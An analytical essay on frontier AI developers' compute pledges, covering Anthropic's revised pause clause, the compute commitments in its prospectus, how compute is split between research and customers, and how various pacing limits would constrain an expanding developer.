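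A fixed baseline is easier to budget for, since OpenAI could not know in 2023 how much capacity it would have in 2027. But most people who heard "20%" probably pictured a fifth of the company's effort, and would have been surprised that OpenAI could keep its promise with little more than 1% of its chips. Growth has the opposite effect on a promise to use less. A developer that promised to train with no more compute than it had in 2023 would have to keep a larger share of its capacity out of training each year as it grew.

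### Anthropic's pause clause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and specified the safeguards each level required. The levels were modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale ever exceeded its ability to meet those requirements.

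Anthropic used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, through either more training compute or better algorithms. The clause therefore limited model capability, and the company could have bought any number of chips without breaking it.

To apply the clause, Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as additional compute. It aimed to set the warning level a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next, because its effective compute could have grown only fourfold. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards for the next safety level were ready, Anthropic would stop training it.

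The company also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", during which its partners would keep access to the existing models. This part of the policy bears most directly on chip contracts, because a company with take-or-pay contracts can afford to stop training only if its finished models earn enough or it has money in reserve.

Anthropic encouraged people to take its commitment to pause seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company described the commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

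At first, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, points out that the second version went further by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic had also said from the beginning that it could amend the whole policy with its board's approval.

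Anthropic revised its promise on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to delay development in only two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay, but only for as long as it keeps that lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The more demanding safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

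Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) added that governments had acted slowly, and that one company could probably not achieve the highest levels of security without their help. It also said that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

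In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to declare that models lacked the abilities that would trigger the next set of requirements. The company saw no way to meet those requirements soon, so admitting that a model had those abilities could have meant a pause of years. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. But any pledge that relies on a developer to judge its own models gives its staff a reason to avoid findings that would harm the company, and that reason grows with the harm.

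Critics accepted much of this reasoning but still thought Anthropic had done wrong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi approved of the company admitting early that it would not keep the old commitments, but held that it had broken promises people relied on. Zvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Zvi also quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had once rebuked a skeptic for calling the conditions for a pause unclear when they were in bold type on the second page.

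In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, participants disagreed about whether Anthropic had committed to pausing. Hubinger wrote that he had only said the policy drew clear lines, and accepted that Anthropic might change them. A critic replied that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

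By the wording of its promise, Anthropic withdrew the promise rather than broke it. It used its published amendment procedure before concluding that a model required a pause. That does not resolve the objection of people who supported or joined the company because its staff had told them the promise was binding. Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an open withdrawal to a commitment the company would not follow.

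The changelog in a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. Anyone who accuses Anthropic of breaching the policy has to check which version applied when the alleged breach occurred.

### Judging new pledges by old ones

A failure rate calculated from these cases would be misleading, because they are famous for having gone badly and kept promises seldom make the news. Anthropic's policy also required stronger protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and the company introduced them in May 2025. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse without something very much like the policy.

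Much of the difference probably comes from how much each company had to give up to keep its promise. Anthropic says that it could add those protections at a reasonable cost, whereas a pause might have left it unable to compete. OpenAI's safety researchers needed GPUs that the company could use for other work. When judging a new pledge, it helps to ask what the developer will have to give up when the pledge falls due, and whether the people who would lose out can also cancel it.

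None of the three developers broke its promise simply by acquiring chips. Musk's acquisition of GPUs did not violate the letter, OpenAI's growth reduced the safety team's share of compute but not the amount the team was owed, and Anthropic's clause did not mention compute capacity.

The history is also a poor guide to what a company will do without a promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Karnofsky did not believe that a policy like Anthropic's would lead any leading developer to slow down significantly on its own. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, although the pause clause was gone and its rivals had made no matching promise. In April, Zvi had promised to admit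 publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage. Whether six weeks qualifies depends on how much work the delay held back.

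## Measuring the expansion and what the compute is used for

How much work a delay holds back depends on how many chips the developer has at the time and what it would have used them for. Developers rarely publish either. They announce deals in gigawatts and sign contracts in dollars, and most say little about how they divide their chips between research and serving customers. Anthropic is the best-documented exception, because it had to disclose its contracts to sell shares in the autumn of 2026.

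### From an announcement to running chips

A company announces new capacity, signs a contract for it, finds someone to finance it, takes delivery and runs work on it. The amount usually shrinks over these five stages, and Anthropic's orders for Google's TPUs show by how much.

In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity coming online "starting in 2027". That wording could describe two gigawatts or ten, and most of the capacity could arrive in 2030. A later statement about Anthropic's fundraising, which the investor GIC posted on its website, put the amount at five gigawatts.

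Anthropic's prospectus lists five-year leases of TPU equipment from Broadcom, with rent of about $161.2 billion before interest. Neither company can cancel the leases except after a default, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (CNA, 2026). Some of this capacity came online in 2026, and more will follow from 2027.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which lenders committed $34.5 billion for a little over 1 GW of Anthropic's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. A second financing, of $63 billion, followed on October 26, with deliveries from 2027 (UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*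 (2026)). If both financings are part of the $161.2 billion of leases, lenders have committed about 60% of that sum.

The lenders in the first deal release their money in about 16 steps as the racks arrive. Racks had begun to arrive by August 2026, and Epoch AI expected the lenders to have paid out around $24 billion, or 70% of the loan, by the summer of 2027. If each rack costs about the same, roughly 0.7 GW of this order will be in place by then. An evaluator needs this kind of figure, which gives the capacity in place by a certain date, and it is much smaller than the five gigawatts in the announcement.

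Delivered racks don't run at full power. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracks average 60 to 80% of full power, and at that rate 0.7 GW of equipment would draw between 0.42 and 0.56 GW.

Outsiders can sometimes track compute deliveries through suppliers' financial reports. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a credit facility, disclosed in Amazon's quarterly report, that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. If Anthropic can draw on that credit, Amazon has probably delivered chips.

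Converting gigawatts into computing capacity requires knowing which chips are used. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, so 1 GW of power for computing equipment can run at most 10,000 racks, or 720,000 GPUs. If each GPU is twice as fast as an H100, that makes 1.44 million H100-equivalents. TPUs and Trainium chips differ in speed and power use, and Anthropic does not disclose how many of each it uses.

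### Dollars per gigawatt

When a company gives only a price, analysts estimate the capacity by dividing the price by the cost per gigawatt, so the estimate depends heavily on which cost they use.

The loans for Anthropic's TPU systems come to a little under $34.5 billion per gigawatt, not including the buildings. Anthropic is renting five data centers through Fluidstack, and the data centers' developers have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. That figure ranges from $7.7 billion at the cheapest site to $13.3 billion at the two most expensive, and it excludes whatever the developers paid from their own funds. Chips and buildings together therefore cost something like $45 billion per gigawatt.

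Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic has long-term commitments of more than $417 billion covering 3.5 GW of dedicated capacity. That is about $119 billion per gigawatt, or 2.6 times the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity. Construction is an upfront cost, while the contract price covers years of use and probably includes electricity, maintenance and the supplier's profit. Some of the money may buy ordinary cloud service on top of the dedicated 3.5 GW.

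An analyst who divided $417 billion by the construction cost would estimate Anthropic's capacity at more than 9 GW. Anthropic's latest total of $900.9 billion in commitments would pay for about 20 GW at the construction cost but only 7.6 GW at the contract price. The lower figure is probably more accurate, since the total consists of contract payments.

### Caps, minimums and ways out

When a developer announces "up to" some amount of capacity, that figure is a maximum. According to the statement on GIC's website, Anthropic had agreed with Amazon on "up to five gigawatts" of new capacity. Its contract obliges it to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Spread over five gigawatts, that is $22 billion per gigawatt, less than half of what it costs to build one. The minimum spend would pay for between 1 and 2.5 gigawatts, so Anthropic will have to spend much more to get all five.

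The agreement with SpaceXAI has a cap of $120.5 billion through 2029, but Anthropic could pay far less. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, the agreement would end by about the end of June 2027, and Anthropic would have paid at most $22 billion from December on. Nearly $100 billion of the cap is therefore optional. A developer that promised to cut its capacity could drop this kind of contract first.

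Other contracts depend on things that have not happened yet. Tom's Hardware reports that the cloud company Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can end $34.9 billion of the roughly $41.3 billion contract with Lambda, another cloud company, if Lambda fails to lease the building in time. The deal with the chipmaker AMD has no fixed dollar amount, though Anthropic expects it to exceed $20 billion.

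### Counting the same capacity twice

One gigawatt of capacity can appear in the news as two projects, one for the chips and one for the building that houses them. The five Fluidstack sites will house Anthropic's TPU systems, so adding the sites' 1.43 GW to the gigawatt of TPUs gives a total of 2.4 GW that counts the TPUs' capacity twice.

The same money can also be counted more than once. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. The $49.7 billion in loans for the TPU systems and the five sites finances that plan, and Anthropic's rent repays the loans, so the announcement, the loans and the rent all cover largely the same chips and buildings.

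Press reports from different months also overlap. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) relayed The Information's report that Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years. The October prospectus does not list that commitment, but it does list a contract with Google for at least $114.5 billion, the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases for Google's chips, and an estimated $125 to $150 billion for TPUs due between 2028 and 2031. The $200 billion presumably covers parts of these, so it should not be added to them.

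Comparisons between developers raise the same problem. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic uses it. Listing the site under both companies counts its capacity twice, while listing it only under SpaceX treats chips that run Claude as if they ran SpaceX's own AI models.

### Why the published totals run from $417 billion to $895.4 billion

Within five weeks in the autumn of 2026, news outlets put Anthropic's commitments at $417 billion, $518 billion, $807 billion and $895.4 billion. The totals differ partly because Anthropic signed new contracts, but also because they are for different dates and count different things, so they don't show that the company doubled its orders in a month.

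Reuters dated the $417 billion to early 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), a summary of a Fortune article, dated it to December 31, 2025. The Reuters date is more plausible because Anthropic had only $54.6 billion in non-cancelable computing commitments at the end of 2025, and its large contracts with Google and Amazon started in April and May. Fortune added the TPUs due from 2028, for a total of $542 to $567 billion.

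The $518 billion comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus and covers six partners. The amounts that CNA gives for each, in billions of dollars, add up to almost exactly that:

111.1 (Google) + 110 (Amazon) + 31.4 (Microsoft) + 161.2 (Broadcom) + 84.5 (xAI) + 20 (AMD) = 518.2

The first four contracts total $413.7 billion, or 79.8% of the $518 billion, so they are evidently the roughly 80% that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The rest is the maximum under a contract that Anthropic can cancel, plus an estimate for a deal with no fixed price. The $518 billion is therefore not quite a minimum, although CNA reported it as "at least" that much.

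In the public prospectus of October 26, the same six partners account for $571.1 billion. The increase comes mainly from the SpaceXAI maximum, which rose to $120.5 billion, and Microsoft's minimum, which rose to $44.9 billion. Nscale and Lambda add $85.9 billion, for a total of $657 billion. With the later TPUs, the total is $782 to $807 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* also gives a total of up to $807 billion and warns that the contracts differ greatly in how easily Anthropic can leave them. Nscale and Lambda may not have been new in October, since the Wall Street Journal, in a passage that thezvi quotes, found both in a draft that still had the lower Microsoft figure.

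The 80% figure does not apply to this longer list. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $430.6 billion of the list's total, or about 55%. Adding Nscale and Lambda, whose contracts Anthropic can leave only in certain cases, raises the share to about 65%.

Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion in an amended prospectus on November 2. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that this total leaves out another $150 to $175 billion in possible payments under deals without fixed amounts. The excluded payments include those for the later TPUs and AMD's chips, both of which are in the $807 billion. Without them, the deals on the October list come to $637 billion, so at least $258 billion of the new total must come from elsewhere. Leases on buildings probably explain much of it, because the spending continues until 2045. The leases on Broadcom's equipment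 last only five years, while Fluidstack's lease at one of the five sites runs for ten years with options for ten more.

| Total | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Long-term commitments in early 2026 | Later contracts; TPUs due from 2028 |
| $518 billion | Six partners in a confidential draft, including a maximum for xAI and an estimate for AMD | Nscale, Lambda and TPUs due from 2028 |
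| $782–807 billion | All deals with amounts in the October prospectus, whether minimums, maximums or estimates | Deals the prospectus mentions without describing |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of commitments and leases on November 2 | $150–175 billion without fixed amounts |
| $900.9 billion | The same, on November 10 | The same |

The prospectus's table of contractual obligations includes only $320 billion of the $895.4 billion, so a reader who checked only the table would miss almost two-thirds of the total. Much of the missing amount is probably for leases on equipment and buildings that Anthropic has yet to receive.

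Following one line of the accounts over time is a safer way to measure growth. Anthropic's purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, grew almost sixfold in less than a year, from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026 and $313.8 billion by the November 2 filing. Comparing the $54.6 billion with the $895.4 billion total would give a sixteenfold increase, but only the total includes leases.

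### What falls due, and when

Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion over a decade, not in the coming year as The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reported. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion total, or about 8%, falls due in the year to September 30, 2027.

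Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $8.95 billion in the first half. The third quarter therefore cost about $9.9 billion, or $39 billion a year. The payments already fixed for the next 12 months are 1.8 times that annual rate, a large increase. The comparison is rough because the company may pay for some capacity before or after using it.

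The largest annual payments come later. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), about half of the total is due by the end of 2030. Subtracting the first $70.7 billion leaves around $380 billion for a little over three years, or $117 billion a year. A pledged slowdown of a few months in 2026 or 2027 would end before most of this capacity arrived.

Long-term contracts also understate the compute a developer can use in the near term. Anthropic was short of capacity for its customers in the third quarter and arranged $5 billion of short-term compute, at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026)). An evaluator who looked only at the long-term commitments would not have predicted that purchase.

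The investment analysts at 22V Research (2026) pieced together Anthropic's deals and estimated that its capacity would grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade, roughly doubling every year. The firm says the timing may be imprecise. The scale is also doubtful if the estimate is read as capacity under contract, because building the additional 28 GW would cost more than $1.2 trillion at $45 billion per gigawatt, well above everything Anthropic has committed to pay through 2045. The estimate makes more sense as a forecast of what Anthropic will order if its revenue keeps growing.

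Few of the published figures separate contracts signed before Amodei's September 12 call for a slower pace from those signed after it. One exception is a Financial Times report that Anthropic agreed in late September to $3.4 billion in commitments for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify it. Generators are useful evidence because a company that buys its own power supply intends to run something at the site, even if it hasn't ordered the chips yet.

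### OpenAI, SpaceX and Google

OpenAI has published less about its contracts but more about its data centers' electrical capacity. Epoch AI converted the disclosed total into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch was less certain about Anthropic's compute, but judged that Anthropic had significantly less than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

In the spring of 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI expected to spend around $45 billion on servers that year and planned to spend about $180 billion in 2029. Anthropic's fixed payments for the same period are lower, at about $117 billion a year, but they cover only contracts it has already signed, while OpenAI's figure is a plan that depends on rapid revenue growth. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project is even harder to compare with Anthropic's commitments, since OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

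SpaceX and Google both supply chips to a competitor. Google's data centers and Broadcom's TPU shipments show how much capacity exists, but part of it goes to Anthropic. To find how much Google could use for its own Gemini models, an evaluator would have to subtract the capacity Google rents out, which its customer contracts mostly list in dollars.

Satellite images make it possible to check an expansion without relying on anyone's accounts. Epoch AI combines them with building permits and company statements. The size and number of a site's coolers indicate how much heat the chips can give off, and therefore how much power they can draw. Repeated images also show whether construction is on schedule. If a site is still bare ground late in 2026, a promised delivery in 2027 looks unlikely.

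Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time for the largest site, or 3.3-fold growth a year, is based on this method. The trend tracks only the largest site at any given time, so it would miss a developer that expanded by renting many medium-sized buildings, such as the five Fluidstack sites, each under half a gigawatt.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic said in April that the new TPUs would "power our frontier Claude models" and help serve its customers. That description covers nearly everything an AI company does with chips. Anthropic's accounts are more informative. The table combines figures from the prospectus with estimates by Tom's Hardware.

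| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The amount for paying customers is an upper limit because it is the company's whole cost of revenue, which may include things other than compute. The amount for R&D is what remains after subtracting that cost and a generous allowance for free users, so it is a lower limit.

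Anthropic's compute bill grew by $6.6 billion between the two periods. About 71% of the increase went to R&D and 21% to paying customers. During the same year its revenue grew fourteenfold. Customer demand is a weak defense of an expansion if most of the added compute went into research, as it did here. But Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to serve all its customers, so it might have spent more on them with more chips. The figures predate the September statements, so they can't show what Anthropic did afterward.

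Dollars are an imperfect measure of computing work. Short-term capacity costs more per chip, and a newer chip does more work for the same money. If Anthropic served customers mostly on expensive short-term chips, customers accounted for an even smaller share of the computing than of the spending.

Other estimates of the split help show how far the accounts can be trusted. Before the prospectus came out, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60/40 split. It calculated the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost 60% of revenue. The total of $6.8 billion is within 8% of the $7.33 billion that Anthropic later disclosed. Outsiders can evidently estimate compute spending fairly closely when they know a company's margins.

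Epoch AI also used share prospectuses to find how two Chinese developers split their compute spending. MiniMax spent about 79% of its compute budget on R&D in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent about 95% in the first half of that year. Both had small revenues, so they had few customers to serve. Anthropic's R&D share rose to 66% while its revenue was growing rapidly, so customer growth does not by itself reduce the share of compute spent on R&D.

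### The share for safety

Some pledges concern what the research is for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures that the company intends to publish regularly, including its compute allocation. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI research and 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out itself.

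If the 6% is a share of R&D compute, safety research took around 4% of all Anthropic's compute. The company calls its figures conservative because it counted work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. That rule is sensible for a company reporting on itself, since the opposite rule would let it label most of its research as safety. But staff still have to decide which projects help both equally, and data from a single week could be unusual.

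The figure is more useful as a baseline. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. If developers did slow down to make their models safe, safety's share of Anthropic's compute should rise above 6%, or Anthropic should at least be able to explain why safety work needed more time but not a larger share of the compute.

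### Why the division can change quickly

A developer can move chips from one job to another without buying or selling any. xAI built Colossus to train its Grok models, but Anthropic later rented capacity there to run Claude for its customers. Techopedia reported that Brown, an Anthropic executive, announced the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" within days.

Anthropic has designed its systems to make such moves easy. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of a recorded discussion, describes how the company uses Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs interchangeably and assigns work to them with its own software. The prospectus gives no rule for how Anthropic divides its chips between training, research and customers, so the company can change the division whenever it likes. The type of chip named in a contract is therefore little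 evidence of what the chips will be used for.

At the third quarter's rate of spending, moving 10 percentage points of Anthropic's compute from customers to research would give researchers another $3.9 billion worth of compute a year, almost as much as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on all R&D compute in 2025. Anthropic could do this without signing a new contract, so nobody studying its filings would notice until the next accounts came out.

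### When research looks like customer service

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to track how compute is divided between training and inference, because it mixes the two. The model writes its attempts at a task by inference, and the training software adjusts the model only after those attempts have been scored.

A rough calculation shows how much of the time goes into writing. A model with N parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes about 2N operations to produce a token, which is a short piece of text, and about 6N to learn from one. If the model learns from everything it writes, writing accounts for 2N out of 8N operations, or 25%. But chips are much less efficient at writing, because the model produces its text one token at a time and the chips spend much of the time fetching data from memory. Suppose they reach 40% of their peak speed while learning and 10% while writing.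 The chip time per token is then proportional to

- writing: 2N ÷ 0.10 = 20N
- learning: 6N ÷ 0.40 = 15N

so writing takes 57% of the time. If the developer discards half of the text and learns only from the rest, the share rises to 73%. These speeds are assumptions, and a developer with better software could bring the share down. Still, a large part of a reinforcement learning run can plausibly look like a model answering questions, and distinguishing the two from outside takes special measurements.

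Work done by AI research agents is even harder to tell apart from customer use. According to Soni, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. These agents read instructions, write code and run tests, much as Claude does for a paying software company. The two uses differ in who gave the instructions and what the code is for. Anthropic's accountants can separate them because they know which accounts belong to employees, but someone who saw only the chips could not.

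This part of R&D compute is also becoming more important. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March. If a pledge limited only training, these agents could still design the next model while the training chips sat idle.

Work for customers can also contribute to AI development. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint thinks these probably include other AI developers that train their models on Claude's answers. The accounts record the compute behind those answers as serving customers, although some of it in effect produced training data for Anthropic's competitors.

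## Testing one expansion plan against six kinds of limit

A hypothetical developer has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents on the day it makes a pledge and 2,000,000 a year later. On the pledge date, it uses 660,000 (66%) for R&D, while the other 340,000 serve customers, run filters against misuse or stand idle. If it keeps the same split, it will use 1,320,000 for R&D after a year. Whether this growth breaks the pledge depends on the kind of limit the pledge contains.

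These numbers are realistic for a leading company. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a worldwide total of more than 15 million in January 2026, so a developer with a million would have held at most a fifteenth of it. Doubling in a year is modest, since the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. The 66% comes from an example in Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in which a developer puts 64% of its compute into R&D that makes models more capable and 2% into customer work that it later trains on. Safety research takes another 4%. Anthropic's accounts also suggest 66% for R&D, but that figure includes safety research.

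### A freeze on capacity

If the developer promised to keep its capacity at the pledge-date level, it breaks the promise as soon as it runs more than 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, whatever the extra chips are used for. None of the other five limits rules out the expansion itself.

A freeze is also the easiest limit to check, because an evaluator only has to count capacity and can ignore how the developer uses it. The count has to be in H100-equivalents, or the developer could add capacity by swapping old chips for faster ones. A freeze prevents a problem that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls "dry tinder". The group, which forecasts AI progress and proposes ways to slow it, worries that a long international slowdown would leave a large stock of chips in use for purposes other than capabilities research. If the agreement collapsed, developers could switch all of them to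 capabilities research at once.

But a freeze does not restrict research below the ceiling. The developer could stop serving customers and use all 1,000,000 chips for R&D, giving R&D 52% more chips than before, without breaking its promise. It could also pay to use another company's chips for research. Dean and Larsen list such external compute among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because a company can slip into using it without intending to deceive anyone.

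Customers would bear much of the harm from a freeze. The Institute for Progress (IFP) similarly objects that a proposed ban on AI data centers would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new capacity to solve other problems. One company's freeze is much milder than a national ban because its customers could go to a competitor, unless every leading developer made the same promise.

### Half the research compute or half the share

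Suppose the developer promises instead to halve the compute it spends on R&D. Its limit is 330,000 H100-equivalents, and a year later that is

330,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 16.5%

of its capacity. If it still used 66%, it would have four times as many chips on R&D as it had promised. To comply, it has to find other work for 1,670,000 chips, almost five times as many as on the pledge date. After another doubling, the limit is 8.25% of capacity.

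Now suppose the company promises to halve the *share* of its compute that goes to R&D, from 66% to 33%. A year later it has 2,000,000 chips, and R&D's 33% share is 660,000, the same number its researchers had at the start. The company would have kept its promise without taking any chips away from R&D. If its capacity had instead grown 3.3-fold, like the world's, its researchers would have 1,089,000 chips, 65% more than at the start.

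The promise still has some effect, because without it R&D would have doubled to 1,320,000 chips. But most people who hear that a company will halve its research share probably expect less research than before. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has suggested a shift of this kind. Leicht calls such promises input limits, because they restrict the resources that go into AI development. He writes that they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but they also seem fairly easy to game.

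A limit set as a fixed amount does not rise as a developer's total compute grows. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests capping a company's spending on R&D compute at zero, or at 10% of what it was spending on compute at the end of 2026. If the invented developer made its pledge at that point, and its spending was proportional to its chips, 10% would pay for 100,000 chips. Those would be 5% of its capacity after one year and 2.5% after two. If computing gets cheaper, a limit in dollars allows more of it, so a limit in H100-equivalents is stricter over time. Neither limit accounts for better algorithms, which let researchers achieve more with the same chips.

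To check a fixed limit, an evaluator needs to know how much compute the developer used for R&D on the pledge date and how much it uses now. The developer gains from a high baseline, so it has a reason to label borderline work as research before the pledge and as something else afterward. To check a share limit, the evaluator needs only the share of compute that currently goes to R&D, which a company can publish without disclosing how many chips it has.

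Share limits need a rule for idle chips. Dean and Larsen treat spare chips, equipment that is down, and new racks that have not started work as idle. If 200,000 of the developer's 2,000,000 chips are in such racks, its 660,000 research chips make up 33% of all its chips but 36.7% of those in use. Unless the pledge counts only chips in use, a developer over its limit could get back under it by accepting delivery of more racks and leaving them switched off.

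The period over which compute use is measured matters for both kinds of limit. A developer that promised to keep R&D to an average of 330,000 chips over a year could use 1,320,000 for three months and none for the other nine. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers publish, every two weeks, how they divide their compute, which would make such a burst visible.

### A research share of 5%

A much tighter limit of 5% allows the developer 100,000 research chips after one year, 85% fewer than the original 660,000. Progress would probably fall by less than 85%, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains.

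The 5% also grows with the company. If capacity doubles every year, the developer has 0.05 × 2^t million research chips after t years. It is back at its old level when

0.05 × 2^t = 0.66, so 2^t = 13.2 and t ≈ 3.7 years.

The same sum works for other shares and faster growth.

| Share allowed for R&D | Research chips after one year of doubling | Years until R&D is back at 660,000, capacity doubling yearly | The same, capacity growing 3.3-fold yearly |
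|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 660,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 400,000 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 15% | 300,000 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 200,000 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 0 | Never | Never |

Dean and Larsen use 20% to illustrate a developer that is holding back. In the post announcing their plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a cap of 15% from January 2027 and say the time gained should go toward setting up something more durable. That work would be urgent because, as the table shows, a developer whose compute grew as fast as the world's capacity would have its old amount of research compute back after about 15 months.

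The 5% figure comes from the AI Futures Project's proposal of August 2026. Under it, the US government would require leading developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. At most 5% would remain for making models more capable. The group is confident that aggressive limits make sense from roughly the time when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that time range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose aggressive limits today, but all favor trying moderate ones now.

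After a year under this plan, the invented developer would have 1,400,000 chips serving customers, 500,000 on safety research and 100,000 on capabilities research. Research would have 600,000 chips in total, only 9% fewer than the 660,000 on the pledge date. If a pledge to cut "R&D" doesn't define whether that includes safety research, the same plan could therefore count as a cut of 85% or of 9%.

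The minimum for customers lets companies keep earning money. The publication rule exists because the group doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capabilities research, since most projects mix the two. A company that used its published share to make its models more capable would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

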